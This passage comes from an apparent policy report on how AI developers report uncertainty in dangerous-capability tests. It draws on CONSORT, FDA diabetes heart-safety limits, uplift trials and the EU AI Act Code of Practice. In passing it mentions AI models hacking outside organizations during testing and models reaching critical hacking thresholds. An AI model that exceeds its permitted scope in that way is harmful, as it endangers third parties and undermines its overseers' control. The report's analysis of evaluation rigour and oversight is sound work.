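CONSORT's record is also mixed. Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Journals that endorsed CONSORT did better than others on 25 of 27 measures of complete reporting. For example, their trials were 1.61 times as likely to explain the sample size (99% interval 1.13 to 2.29). Only five of the 25 differences were significant at the 1% level, and the difference in reporting effect sizes and precision was not one of them. None of the evaluations was a randomized experiment, so the endorsing journals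 may have been better to begin with.

Turner and colleagues blame weak enforcement for part of the remaining gap. A journal could count as endorsing CONSORT just by recommending it in the instructions to authors. Even compulsory checklists were unreliable, as Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018) found in *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported*. They randomly selected 12 trials from three journals that require a completed checklist. Six trials needed a specialized version of the checklist, and none of them used one. Of the other six, only one paper matched its own checklist on every item examined, even though the journals published the checklists for anyone to compare. The sample is tiny, and the items examined did not include precision.

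### Why psychology changed less

Psychologists have criticized significance tests for longer than doctors have, and some psychology editors also tried to change how results were reported. Fidler describes attempts in the 1990s at three journals, including *Memory and Cognition*. Most of the changes were small and short-lived, and they rarely spread to other journals. The American Psychological Association set up a task force in 1996 and revised its publication manual in 2001, again with little apparent effect. In 2003, about 85% of articles in ten leading medical journals reported confidence intervals. In ten leading psychology journals, 98% of empirical articles still used significance tests.

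Editors in both medicine and psychology could reject papers, so this power alone does not explain the difference between the fields. Medical editors acted at about the same time and then wrote a common rule, while a psychologist who disliked one editor's policy could submit the paper elsewhere. Medical authors also had a suitable textbook and software within three years of the BMJ's policy, but psychologists had to wait until the 2000s for equivalent books.

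Statisticians also reviewed medical papers before publication. Altman refereed for the BMJ, and in one run of 100 papers (none of them randomized trials), 59 used confidence intervals and 8 used them inappropriately. A common mistake is to give a separate interval for each group instead of one for the difference between them. A statistician would catch this mistake even in a paper that passed a checklist covering only whether intervals were included.

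Psychology did supply some of the best evidence that intervals help readers. Fidler gave students the results of a small study with a sizable but non-significant effect. When the results were presented as a significance test, 44% of 55 students wrongly took them as evidence of no effect, compared with 18% when they were presented as a confidence interval. Readers of a rule-out claim most need to avoid this error.

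Intervals also caused some confusion. In another group of 180 students, 73% wrongly thought a 90% interval is wider than a 95% interval for the same data, and only 16% knew that intervals get narrower as samples grow. A developer should therefore say in words whether the interval reaches the danger threshold, rather than leave readers to work it out from a chart.

### What AI conferences ask for

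AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences, which review and reject papers as journals do. NeurIPS, one of the largest, introduced a checklist for authors in 2021. According to *standard error of what now* (Recht, 2025), the checklist's one line on statistics that year asked whether authors had reported error bars. By 2024 the guidance on that question had grown to a long paragraph.

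The current version appears in the checklist attached to *To Align or Not To Align* (2026). Authors should report error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests at least for their main claims. They should state what variation the bars capture, whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error, and how they were calculated. Bars of one standard error are acceptable if the paper labels them. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to the main language-processing conferences, also asks about error bars and whether a result comes from a single run.

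Applying the NeurIPS questions to system cards would reveal the unlabeled ± in Anthropic's table of harmful requests and the unreported number of runs in OpenAI's biology tests. But the questions have little force even at NeurIPS. In its instructions to authors, NeurIPS (2026) says it will reject papers that lack the checklist, but that answering "No" to a question is generally not grounds for rejection. Its example of an acceptable reason for answering "No" is that error bars would take too much computing.

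*Rollout Cards* (2026) gives a better reason for omitting error bars. It reports exact counts for an analysis that regraded existing results by a fixed procedure, because repeating the analysis would always give the same answer. This is sound if readers care only about those results. If they want to know how often the same thing would happen with other agents or tasks, the counts have sampling error.

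Nobody seems to have measured compliance with the NeurIPS question the way Fidler measured compliance with Rothman's policy. The review of 445 benchmarks from leading conferences found few uncertainty estimates, which suggests that compliance is low. Developers may be reporting uncertainty more often even without a rule. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo describes seeing more charts with error bars on social media in the previous month.

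Recht, a machine learning researcher, thinks the whole effort is misguided. He argues that nobody has shown the rules improve NeurIPS papers. He also finds it absurd that the conference asks how authors calculated their error bars but does not require them to release their code. He writes that researchers should "just look at the answers" on a test with 15 questions, because a machine that solves even one hard problem is interesting.

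Recht's argument works for showing that a model can do something, but not for showing that it can't. If a model fails all 15 questions, reading its answers may show why, but the 95% upper bound on its success rate is still 18%. Recht also accepts that regulators need statistical tests when they approve drugs. Deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards is more like approving a drug than choosing papers for a conference.

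Some medical statisticians raised objections that apply more directly to system cards. Jørgen Hilden warned against presenting intervals when there are major threats to accuracy besides sampling error, and another critic pointed out that the patients in a trial are not a random sample. Dangerous-capability tests have both problems. Altman and colleagues replied that Hilden's warning was reasonable but did not make all intervals meaningless. An uncertainty budget addresses much of his objection by listing the other threats beside the interval.

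### Who could act as the editor

A developer publishes its system card on its own website, usually on the day it releases the model. No editor or statistician has to approve the card, so the company can release the model even if the card omits every confidence interval. The company's researchers may later submit some of the results to a conference, but by then the company has chosen its safeguards.

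Organizations that own benchmarks could take over part of the editor's role. For example, SecureBio, which supplies OpenAI with virology questions, could require developers who use them to publish the number of questions and runs, how refusals were treated, a labeled 95% interval, and a sentence on whether the interval reaches the threshold. If a company ignored these conditions, the owner could withhold the next version of the test, which is the closest equivalent to rejecting a paper.

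A benchmark owner who set requirements alone would have the same trouble as the psychology editors, because a developer could switch to another benchmark. Several owners would need to adopt the same requirements, as the medical editors did in 1988. Even then, the requirements would not cover tests that developers build themselves, such as OpenAI's set of research bugs or Anthropic's CoBench.

Outside testers that publish their own reports can start reporting confidence intervals without anyone's agreement. AISI and METR already give readers more information than most developers do. Irregular could have added intervals to its report on GPT-6 Astra in minutes. Testers could also require by contract that developers quote the interval whenever they quote the score. But testers depend on developers for access to unreleased models, and a developer might prefer a less demanding tester. Medical journals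 were in a stronger position because researchers needed to publish in them.

Large customers have the most commercial power. Manufacturers that needed calibrations with stated uncertainties helped force scale-servicing firms to provide them, and a government department or bank that buys AI for thousands of staff could write a similar requirement into its contract. But most customers care more about whether a model does their work well than about whether it could help someone make a weapon. Governments and insurers have more reason to ask for stated uncertainties, since they may have to pay for the damage if a dangerous capability is wrongly ruled out.

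## How drug regulators turned the interval into a condition of approval

Drug regulation is the clearest case of a government making companies prove a safety claim within a stated margin of error. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it in the United States, and for some drugs it has compared one end of a confidence interval with a fixed limit. Congress gave the FDA the power to make such rules in 1962, but the agency did not make them until decades later.

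### The burden moves to the company

Before 1962, a company could start selling a drug 60 days after filing with the FDA unless the agency objected. Congress ended that arrangement with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in October 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had blocked thalidomide from the American market, and Neal Museum's *Drug Regulation in the United States Part II* (2024) credits her decision with winning public support for stronger rules.

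Under the *Drug Amendments of 1962*, nobody may ship a new drug across state lines without an approval. The government must refuse approval if the company's tests do not show that the drug is safe, or if the government "has insufficient information" to decide. A safety trial that is too small to settle the question therefore hurts the company that ran it, whereas an AI test that is too small to rule out a dangerous capability usually helps the developer.

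Companies also had to prove that their drugs worked, with evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". The law did not define a well-controlled trial, so the FDA had to. According to a history by the FDA, the agency increasingly took over the voluntary testing standards of the American Medical Association and other bodies. It issued rules on well-controlled trials in 1969, but a federal court struck them down because the agency had not first allowed public comment. The FDA reissued them in May 1970. They called for a written plan, a comparison group, steps to reduce bias in assigning patients, and appropriate statistical methods.

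Drug makers challenged these requirements and lost. Upjohn defended Panalba, a combination antibiotic, by citing years of good sales and the support of many doctors. In 1970 a federal appeals court ruled that commercial success and doctors' acceptance were not substantial evidence. In 1973 the Supreme Court upheld the FDA's rules and its power to deny a hearing to a company without a well-controlled trial. Anthropic's main evidence that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace its senior researchers is the daily experience of its staff, which is uncomfortably similar to Upjohn's evidence.

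### Deciding what to estimate

A company with enough data can often find some analysis that favors its drug, so regulators want to see the analysis plan first. The International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH) writes common guidelines for drug regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States. In 1995 it decided to add one on statistics, based on an existing European guideline (Lewis, 1999, *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials (ICH E9)*). The three regulators endorsed the new guideline in February 1998, and the FDA issued it as non-binding guidance.

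E9 asks companies to name the main outcome and the method of analysis in the trial's protocol, and to settle the remaining details before anyone learns which patients got the drug. It also asks them to report estimates with confidence intervals whenever possible, and warns that a non-significant difference does not show that two treatments are equivalent. To claim equivalence, a company has to choose the largest acceptable difference (the margin) in advance and show that the confidence interval stays inside it.

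Even a planned interval can leave readers unsure what it describes. Suppose a tenth of patients stop taking a drug because of side effects. The company could estimate the drug's effect on everyone assigned to it, or the effect if everyone had kept taking it, and the answers may differ. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019) calls the exact quantity being estimated an estimand. Defining an estimand requires specifying five things, which apply equally well to a human uplift study.

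| What to define | In a diabetes drug trial | In a human uplift study |
|---|---|---|
| Treatments compared | Drug or placebo, each with usual care | AI and the internet, or the internet alone |
| Population | Adults with diabetes and a high risk of heart disease | Novices with little laboratory experience |
| Outcome | First heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death | Completing a set of tasks within eight weeks |
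| Events that complicate the outcome | Patients stop taking the drug | Participants quit, or the model refuses to help |
| Summary | Ratio of event rates | Ratio of completion rates, or the difference |

According to GMP News' *ICH E9 Addendum adopted*, companies should report how often and when complicating events happened in each group, and should amend the protocol if they change the estimand.

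A refusal is this kind of event, so an ICH-style plan would specify in advance how to count the refusals that made GPT-6 Astra's biology scores ambiguous.

The choice of summary statistic can matter just as much. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes novices with AI as 4.16 times "more accurate", but that figure is an odds ratio. Their accuracy was only about 3.4 times that of novices without AI. If a developer had set its threshold at a fourfold improvement, the result would meet it only if the threshold referred to the odds ratio.

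Planning does not help if sponsors never publish unwelcome results. A 2007 US law requires sponsors of many drug trials to post their results in a public database, even if they are unfavorable, generally within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. The law allows daily fines for violations, but the FDA did not send its first formal notice of noncompliance until 2021.

### Two rules with a limit for the interval

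The maker of a generic drug has to show bioequivalence instead of repeating the original trials. This means showing that its product delivers the active ingredient to the bloodstream at about the same rate and in about the same amount as the original. Volunteers usually take both products on separate occasions. The company then calculates the ratio of the two products' averages, with a 90% confidence interval, for both total exposure and peak concentration. Both intervals have to lie entirely between 80% and 125%.

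The limits are uneven around 100% because 125% is the reciprocal of 80%, which makes the result the same whichever product is the numerator. A 90% interval leaves a 5% chance of error at each end, so a product whose true ratio is on or beyond a limit has at most a 5% chance of passing.

Suppose two generics both have an observed ratio of 95%. One company tests 24 volunteers whose readings vary by about 20% from one occasion to the next, and gets an interval of 86% to 105%. The other tests 12 volunteers whose readings vary by 30%, and gets 76% to 118%. Neither difference is statistically significant, so either company could use a significance test to call its product equivalent. Under the interval rule, the second study fails because it is less precise, and its sponsor has to pay for a larger one.

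The FDA applied the same idea to safety after a scare about diabetes drugs. It had been approving these drugs mainly because they lowered blood sugar, assuming this would reduce patients' complications. In 2007, an analysis of more than 40 mostly small trials linked one of them, rosiglitazone, to a 43% higher risk of heart attack. The next year, an advisory panel voted 14 to 2 in favor of requiring a long-term heart safety trial, or equivalent evidence, for every new drug that lowers blood sugar.

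FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) set two limits for the upper end of the 95% interval around the risk ratio, which is the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events with the drug divided by the rate without it:

- Below 1.8, the FDA could approve the drug.
- Between 1.3 and 1.8, the company would generally have to run a further trial after approval to bring the upper end below 1.3.
- Below 1.3, it would generally not need a further trial.

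The guidance required companies to consider more than the upper end of the interval. It said that an estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end was below 1.8. On the logarithmic scale that statisticians use for ratios, the lower end of such an interval would be at least 1.25, which is good evidence that the drug causes harm.

These limits determine how large a trial must be. With two equal groups, the standard error of the logarithm of the risk ratio is about 2/√d, where d is the total number of events. For a drug with no effect on risk to have a 90% chance of getting its upper end below a limit L, the trial needs

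d = 4 × (1.96 + 1.282)² / (ln L)²

The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval, and the 1.282 keeps the chance of failing through bad luck to 10%. The required number of events is 122 for L = 1.8 and 611 for L = 1.3. A company passes if the observed ratio is below about 1.26 with 122 events, or below about 1.11 with 611.

A drug that truly raised the risk by 30% would have passed the looser 1.8 test about 44% of the time with 122 events, but the 1.3 test only 2.5% of the time. The FDA accepted weaker evidence for a first decision, then required stronger evidence while patients were already using the drug.

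### Ten years of heart trials

Before the guidance, companies had collected too few events to conclude much. An FDA (2018) review gives the number of events for three drugs before the guidance and in the large trials that followed. The table adds the observed ratios from *Exposure–Response Analysis of Cardiovascular Outcome Trials With Incretin-Based Therapies* and intervals calculated with the formula above.

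| Drug | Earlier events | Upper end if both groups had equal rates | Later events | Observed ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saxagliptin | 40 | 1.86 | 1,222 | 1.00 | 0.89 to 1.12 |
| Liraglutide | 38 | 1.89 | 1,302 | 0.87 | 0.78 to 0.97 |
| Alogliptin | 18 | 2.52 | 621 | 0.96 | 0.82 to 1.12 |

With so few early events, even an equal split between drug and control would have left the interval's upper bound above the 1.8 limit. The upper bounds of the later intervals are all well below 1.3. The simple formula works well here, since its interval for liraglutide matches the one the investigators published.

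By October 2018, eight drugs had completed such trials. None showed an increase in these heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, and some reduced them. The semaglutide trial was designed only to rule out a ratio of 1.8, using at least 122 events. It recorded 254 events, and the ratio was 0.74, with an interval from 0.58 to 0.95, according to *Emerging Treatments for Obesity*.

The trials found problems beyond the risk they were set up to measure. *Impact of Regulatory Guidance on Evaluating Cardiovascular Risk of New Glucose-Lowering Therapies* (Granger and Sharma, 2020) reports that saxagliptin raised the risk of heart failure (ratio 1.27, interval 1.07 to 1.51) and that canagliflozin nearly doubled the risk of amputation (ratio 1.97, interval 1.41 to 2.75). Smaller trials would probably have missed the increase in heart failure.

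The heart trials were expensive. Regier, Venkat and Close (2016), in *More Than 7 Years of Hindsight*, write that each trial typically involved 5,000 to 15,000 people and that the first six together enrolled almost 50,000. They blame high costs for falling investment in diabetes drugs, although they work for a firm that does business with the industry. Granger and Sharma mention $2 billion, but that figure covers a drug's whole path from discovery to approval, not just a heart trial.

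Regier and colleagues interviewed ten experts, who disagreed about whether the trials were worth it. Steven Nissen, the cardiologist who led the rosiglitazone analysis, promised to "fight like a demon" to keep them. Silvio Inzucchi called it an enormous waste to prove heart safety for a drug that nobody had suspected of harm, but he softened that view after a trial he helped run found that empagliflozin cut cardiovascular deaths by 38%. By then the FDA had also cleared rosiglitazone, the drug that had prompted the trial requirement.

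In 2018 the FDA asked its advisers whether every new drug of this type should still have to rule out an unacceptable heart risk, even without any sign of one. They voted 10 to 9 to keep the requirement, and AJMC's *Narrow Vote Calls for Keeping Drug Safety Trials but Many See Changes* reports that members on both sides wanted to adjust it. Sharma, Pagidipati and colleagues describe a discussion in which a separate group of researchers, companies and regulators recommended dropping the 1.8 limit and requiring 1.3 before approval.

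The FDA, by contrast, withdrew both limits in a draft guidance, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), because none of the trials had found the danger they were designed to detect. It asked instead for a minimum amount of experience with the drug, including 4,000 patient-years in late-stage trials and at least 600 patients with established heart disease. It kept the option of requiring enough events to exclude a meaningful risk if a particular drug raises concern.

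The FDA's decision was reasonable for a class of drugs with a decade of reassuring results. Those results do not prove that the limits were useless, because companies may have dropped riskier drugs early, expecting them to fail. AI developers have no comparable record, and Astra has already reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking.

### Anthropic's ratio and its error

Human uplift studies are the closest thing in AI to a drug trial. Anthropic has run several in which participants spend up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a bioweapon, some with only the internet and others with a version of Claude without safeguards. In the 2025 trial for Claude Opus 4, each group had only eight to ten people, and Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists no such trial for the other six developers it covers.

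The Anthropic system card for Claude Opus 4 discusses this trial. The scores commonly quoted from it are 63% ± 13 points with Claude and 25% ± 13 points without, a ratio of 2.5. Under the thresholds quoted with them, a ratio of 5 would mean significant additional risk and a ratio below 2.8 would be acceptable, so 2.5 looks like a pass.

The errors tell a different story. In a ratio, relative errors combine by the sum of their squares. The relative error is 13/63, or 21%, for the group with Claude and 13/25, or 52%, for the control group, which gives

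√(0.21² + 0.52²) ≈ 0.56

for the ratio. The interval then depends on what the ± represents. The table shows the simple calculation, done on the logarithmic scale, and Fieller's method, which deals better with an uncertain denominator.

| Meaning of ± 13 | Simple 95% interval for the ratio | Fieller's interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.8 to 7.5 | No upper limit |
| Half-width of a 95% interval | 1.4 to 4.4 | 1.6 to 5.4 |
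| Standard deviation between people, nine per group | 1.7 to 3.6 | 1.8 to 3.9 |

Every interval in the table extends above 2.8, so the trial did not show that the model was below the lower threshold. If the ± is a standard error, the trial also could not rule out a true control-group score near zero, and the ratio could then be arbitrarily large.

Anthropic concluded that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" (quoted in Ho and Berg) and released the model with the stricter ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. That was the right decision given the results. A rule like the FDA's would have required any developer with these numbers to do the same.

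The control group contributes 86% of the variance in the ratio, so extra participants would have helped most there. A developer can also calculate the necessary trial size beforehand, as drug companies do. Under the most favorable reading, individual scores have a standard deviation of 13 points. If the model's true ratio were 2, a trial with about 32 people per group would then have a 90% chance of getting the upper end of the interval below 2.8. If the true ratio were 2.5, the trial would need about 300 people per group.

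### A trial in a real laboratory

The 2025 laboratory trial of novices working with AI had 153 participants, far more than Anthropic's trial. The research organization Active Site ran it with partners and published it in February 2026. Hong and colleagues followed many of the practices drug regulators expect. They registered the trial in advance, randomly assigned the participants, had assessors judge results without knowing who had used AI, and registered the statistical plan before learning which group was which.

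On the main outcome, completing all three core tasks, the interval for the ratio between the groups reached 2.62. A drug with an interval reaching that high would have failed to meet even the looser limit in the diabetes guidance, 1.8. The interval was so wide because too few people completed the tasks. If 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, as happened here, a trial would need about 860 people per group for a 90% chance of ruling out a ratio of 1.8, assuming that AI made no difference. At the 19% completion rate that Hong and colleagues had expected, it would need about 260 per group.

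The results for cell culture, a much easier task, were more precise. With AI, 69% of participants succeeded, compared with 55% without it, a ratio of 1.25 (approximate interval 0.97 to 1.60). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the ratio was 1.28 (1.02 to 1.60). The benefit was therefore statistically significant among people who kept attending, but not among everyone assigned to use AI. Because the plan defined the main outcome and both sets of participants, Hong and colleagues could not quietly choose the more striking result. Comparing everyone as assigned is also safer, since the people who stayed may have differed between the groups.

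Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in a Bayesian analysis that they had not planned and clearly label as post hoc. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is probably the best single summary of the trial, but a regulator would give it less weight than a planned analysis, because researchers can choose a model after seeing which one gives an interesting answer. Hong and colleagues limited this problem by selecting the model through cross-validation, which tests how well each candidate predicts data held back from it, and by checking that the alternatives gave broadly similar pooled results.

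The diabetes trials enrolled patients at high risk of heart disease so that enough events would occur. Future uplift studies could similarly enroll people with some laboratory training, who would finish more often. The results would then apply to them and not to complete novices. Several of Regier's experts likewise complained that results from high-risk patients might mislead doctors treating everyone else.

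Cell culture alone is a poor stand-in for making a virus, so its result matters less, even though the interval is narrower. The FDA had a similar problem with blood sugar, which was quick to measure but did not show whether a drug was safe for the heart. AI developers' question sets have the same weakness.

### Faster models and deliberate harm

The most practical obstacle to copying the FDA is that developers may release new AI models before a trial's results come out. Liraglutide was approved in 2010 and the results of its heart trial came out in 2016, according to *Evaluation of Consistency of Treatment Response Across Regions*, but the drug didn't change in that time. The novice laboratory trial took eight weeks and its results came out about six months later, by which time Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic published the card for Claude Opus 5 five months after that, and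 it released versions 5.1 and 5.2 of its most capable model about ten weeks apart.

A reassuring result therefore goes out of date quickly, but a finding of substantial uplift stays valid longer, because later models will probably help at least as much. Regulators could also copy the two-stage design of the diabetes guidance. A developer would meet a loose limit before release, keep strict safeguards in place, and relax them only if a larger trial met a tighter limit. This would not work for a model whose weights anyone can download, since the developer cannot add safeguards to copies that other people already have.

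Drug trials also count the harm itself. Heart attacks are common enough among high-risk patients that a trial of 9,340 people recorded 1,302 events. No trial can count bioweapon attacks, so an uplift study has to measure some earlier step, and its interval leaves out the uncertainty about whether that step would lead to an attack. The average effect may also be the wrong quantity to measure for an AI model. A heart drug's risk to the public depends on its effect on a typical patient, but the danger from an AI model may come from a few determined people who get much more out of it than most study participants would.

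Despite both problems, a regulator can still set a limit for the upper end of an interval, as long as everyone understands which outcome the limit refers to. The FDA's power is harder to reproduce. The agency stated on every page of its diabetes guidance that the recommendations were nonbinding, and it suggested that companies could often meet the limits by pooling trials already under way. But Regier and colleagues found that every new type of diabetes drug approved after 2008 had gone through a dedicated heart trial. Companies followed the advice because the FDA could refuse to approve their drugs, whereas an AI developer in the United States can release a model without any agency's approval.

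## What AI laws and official guidance now ask for

AI developers do not need a regulator's approval to release a model in the European Union. Since August 2, 2026, however, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model after its release.

The Commission enforces the AI Act through its AI Office. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them and to reduce "systemic risks", such as chemical and biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The evaluation methods must reflect the state of the art, but the Act does not describe any. Most of these developers rely on a voluntary code of practice for that detail.

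### Statistics as an example

Independent experts wrote the Code, and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies can prove they comply with the Act in other ways, but signing reduces their paperwork.

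The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, commits signatories to evaluating their models with "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts. Internal validity means results are as accurate as possible within the test. External validity means they are a fair guide to how the model behaves outside it. Reproducibility means others can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions.

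Statistics appear only under internal validity. A company may show this with, for example, large enough samples, measures of statistical significance and power, repeated runs under different conditions, close inspection of transcripts, or graders who do not know which model they are grading. Because these are only examples, a company could inspect transcripts closely and calculate no statistics. The chapter never mentions confidence intervals or standard errors.

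The wording matters because Samwald and colleagues define "including" as introducing a required minimum, but here they used "e.g." instead.

Signatories also promise evaluations that are at least "state of the art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research, beyond accepted best practice. Good methods for calculating intervals are public, so the AI Office could argue that a percentage without an interval falls short. It would be a weak defence for a company to say that few researchers report intervals, since the state of the art is supposed to be ahead of what most people do.

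### A safety margin of no fixed size

The Code has stricter requirements for decisions than for measurements. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers, which work like capability thresholds, and apply a safety margin when they judge whether a model's risk is acceptable. The margin must account for uncertainty in the assessment, such as weak elicitation and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Signatories must then describe the margin to the AI Office, along with the foreseeable conditions under which their reasoning would no longer hold.

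This comes close to a decision rule, but the margin only has to be "appropriate", and two developers could both call their margins appropriate yet reach opposite decisions on the same result. In the worked error budget for a hacking test, the published score was 30%, the upper end of the interval was 42%, and the danger threshold was 40%. A developer who added a margin of 5 points would get 35% and clear the model. A developer whose margin had to cover the whole error budget would add 12 points, get 42%, and not clear it.

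The phrase about historical accuracy is one of the best in the chapter. A developer could list its past rule-out claims and note which ones later evidence overturned, much as researchers checked their own record on physical constants.

Appendix 2.2 lets a company treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one only if the new model's scores on relevant benchmarks are all lower than or equal to the earlier model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The company may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk, and it must allow for measurement error with a "sufficiently wide safety margin".

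Almost every model would fail a literal reading of the rule on scores. If two equally capable models take ten independent benchmarks, the newer one has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring higher on none of the ten. The rule needs some tolerance, and the Code does not specify how much.

A loose reading would repeat the mistake that doctors made with small negative trials. Suppose the old model solves 12 of 40 tasks and the new one solves 19 of another 40. The difference is not statistically significant, so a company might call it a margin of error, although the new model could be far more capable. A stricter reading would require the company to show that any increase is small:

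| Tasks per model, both scoring 30% | Upper bound on the increase, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 40 | 17 points |
| 400 | 5.3 points |
| 1,440 | 2.8 points |

These bounds assume separate, independent tasks. To have a 90% chance of ruling out an increase of 5 points between two equally capable models, a company would need about 1,440 tasks for each. It would need fewer if both models attempted the same tasks and tended to succeed on the same ones.

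A company that can claim this status escapes several other checks. Signatories normally have to bring in independent evaluators before release. After release, they have to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and generally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. These terms provide much of what a rival team would need to check a developer's result. A company with a "similarly safe" model is exempt from both duties and from publishing a summary. The rule on measurement error therefore helps determine whether anyone outside the company can check its results.

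### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

Before putting a model on the European market, a signatory writes a Model Report for the AI Office. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding systemic risk. It must also describe the tasks, how the signatory ran and scored them, how it elicited the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with human baselines and with other model versions and settings. The signatory is not explicitly required to report the number of tasks, the number of attempts, or an uncertainty interval.

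The company must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five is too few to check a grader. If the grader misgraded 10% of attempts, there would be a 59% chance that the five samples included none of its errors. The AI Office would need 29 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, and it has the right to ask for more than five.

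The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except those required by national security laws. The public may get much less, because signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards, and the summary needs only "high-level descriptions" of the results. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish far more in their system cards. The AI Office may also have intervals that those cards leave out, but the Code does not guarantee it.

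### The Commission's new powers

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three escalating powers. The AI Office can demand documents and information. If these are not enough, or if its panel of independent scientists raises an alert, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access through an interface or to the source code. It can then require the company to comply, reduce a risk, or take the model off the market.

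Companies that break the rules face fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, 3% would exceed €9 billion. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, models released before August 2, 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use formal powers when these are not sufficient, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, dates the first formal requests to August 24, three weeks after the powers began, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He adds that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties to evaluate models and reduce risk. Mills (2026), in *EU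 AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives a later date, September 1, and puts the number of companies at more than 30.

The Commission sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their models hacked outside organizations during tests in the summer. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the AI Office was asking about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. In November the Commission also wanted to know how the two companies had changed their risk assessments, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

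*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Legal experts doubt that the Act covers these incidents, since it exempts research and both happened during testing. If they are right, the Act may also not require uncertainty reporting for many dangerous-capability tests, because developers run them before release.

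So far, the Commission has not publicly named statistical uncertainty as a subject of its questions. It may also lack the people to pursue the matter. Published staff counts differ:

- Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave 36 people for the unit in July.
- Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* quotes Virkkunen as giving more than 40 in the AI safety unit, out of more than 140 in the whole office.
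- Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 in the safety and compliance units combined, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027.

Pay makes hiring harder. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, the office has advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn seven figures. The office does get outside help from a panel of 60 independent experts and from its lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, whose work covers model testing (the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026)).

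Three campaign groups, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, have sent EU leaders an open letter, which Uuk summarizes. They object that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results. Standard statistics would help a small office do this, because one official can check an interval in minutes if the report gives the number of tasks and attempts, while rerunning the test could take weeks.

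### American laws leave the method to developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they set and assess capability thresholds, use outside evaluators, and incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law does not mention sample sizes, uncertainty intervals or any other feature of a sound measurement.

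The law could still support uncertainty reporting indirectly. Developers must follow their own frameworks, so a company that promised labeled 95% intervals in its framework would have a legal duty to publish them. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A company could avoid that risk by not making such a promise, so the law also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep frameworks vague.

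The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer might break this rule if it announced a confident rule-out while its own analysis put the upper bound above the threshold. A developer that never calculated the bound would be harder to catch, which gives developers a reason not to calculate it.

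New York's RAISE Act initially came closer to regulating test methods. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after lawmakers agreed to amendments that made it much more like California's law. Both laws rely on developers' own published frameworks and do not prescribe statistics.

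U.S. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on September 24, 2026. Mills reports that it would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A standing board is better placed than a legislature to set and revise technical rules, if the law lets it. Setting them could still take decades, as it did at the FDA.

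### Guidance that asks for more

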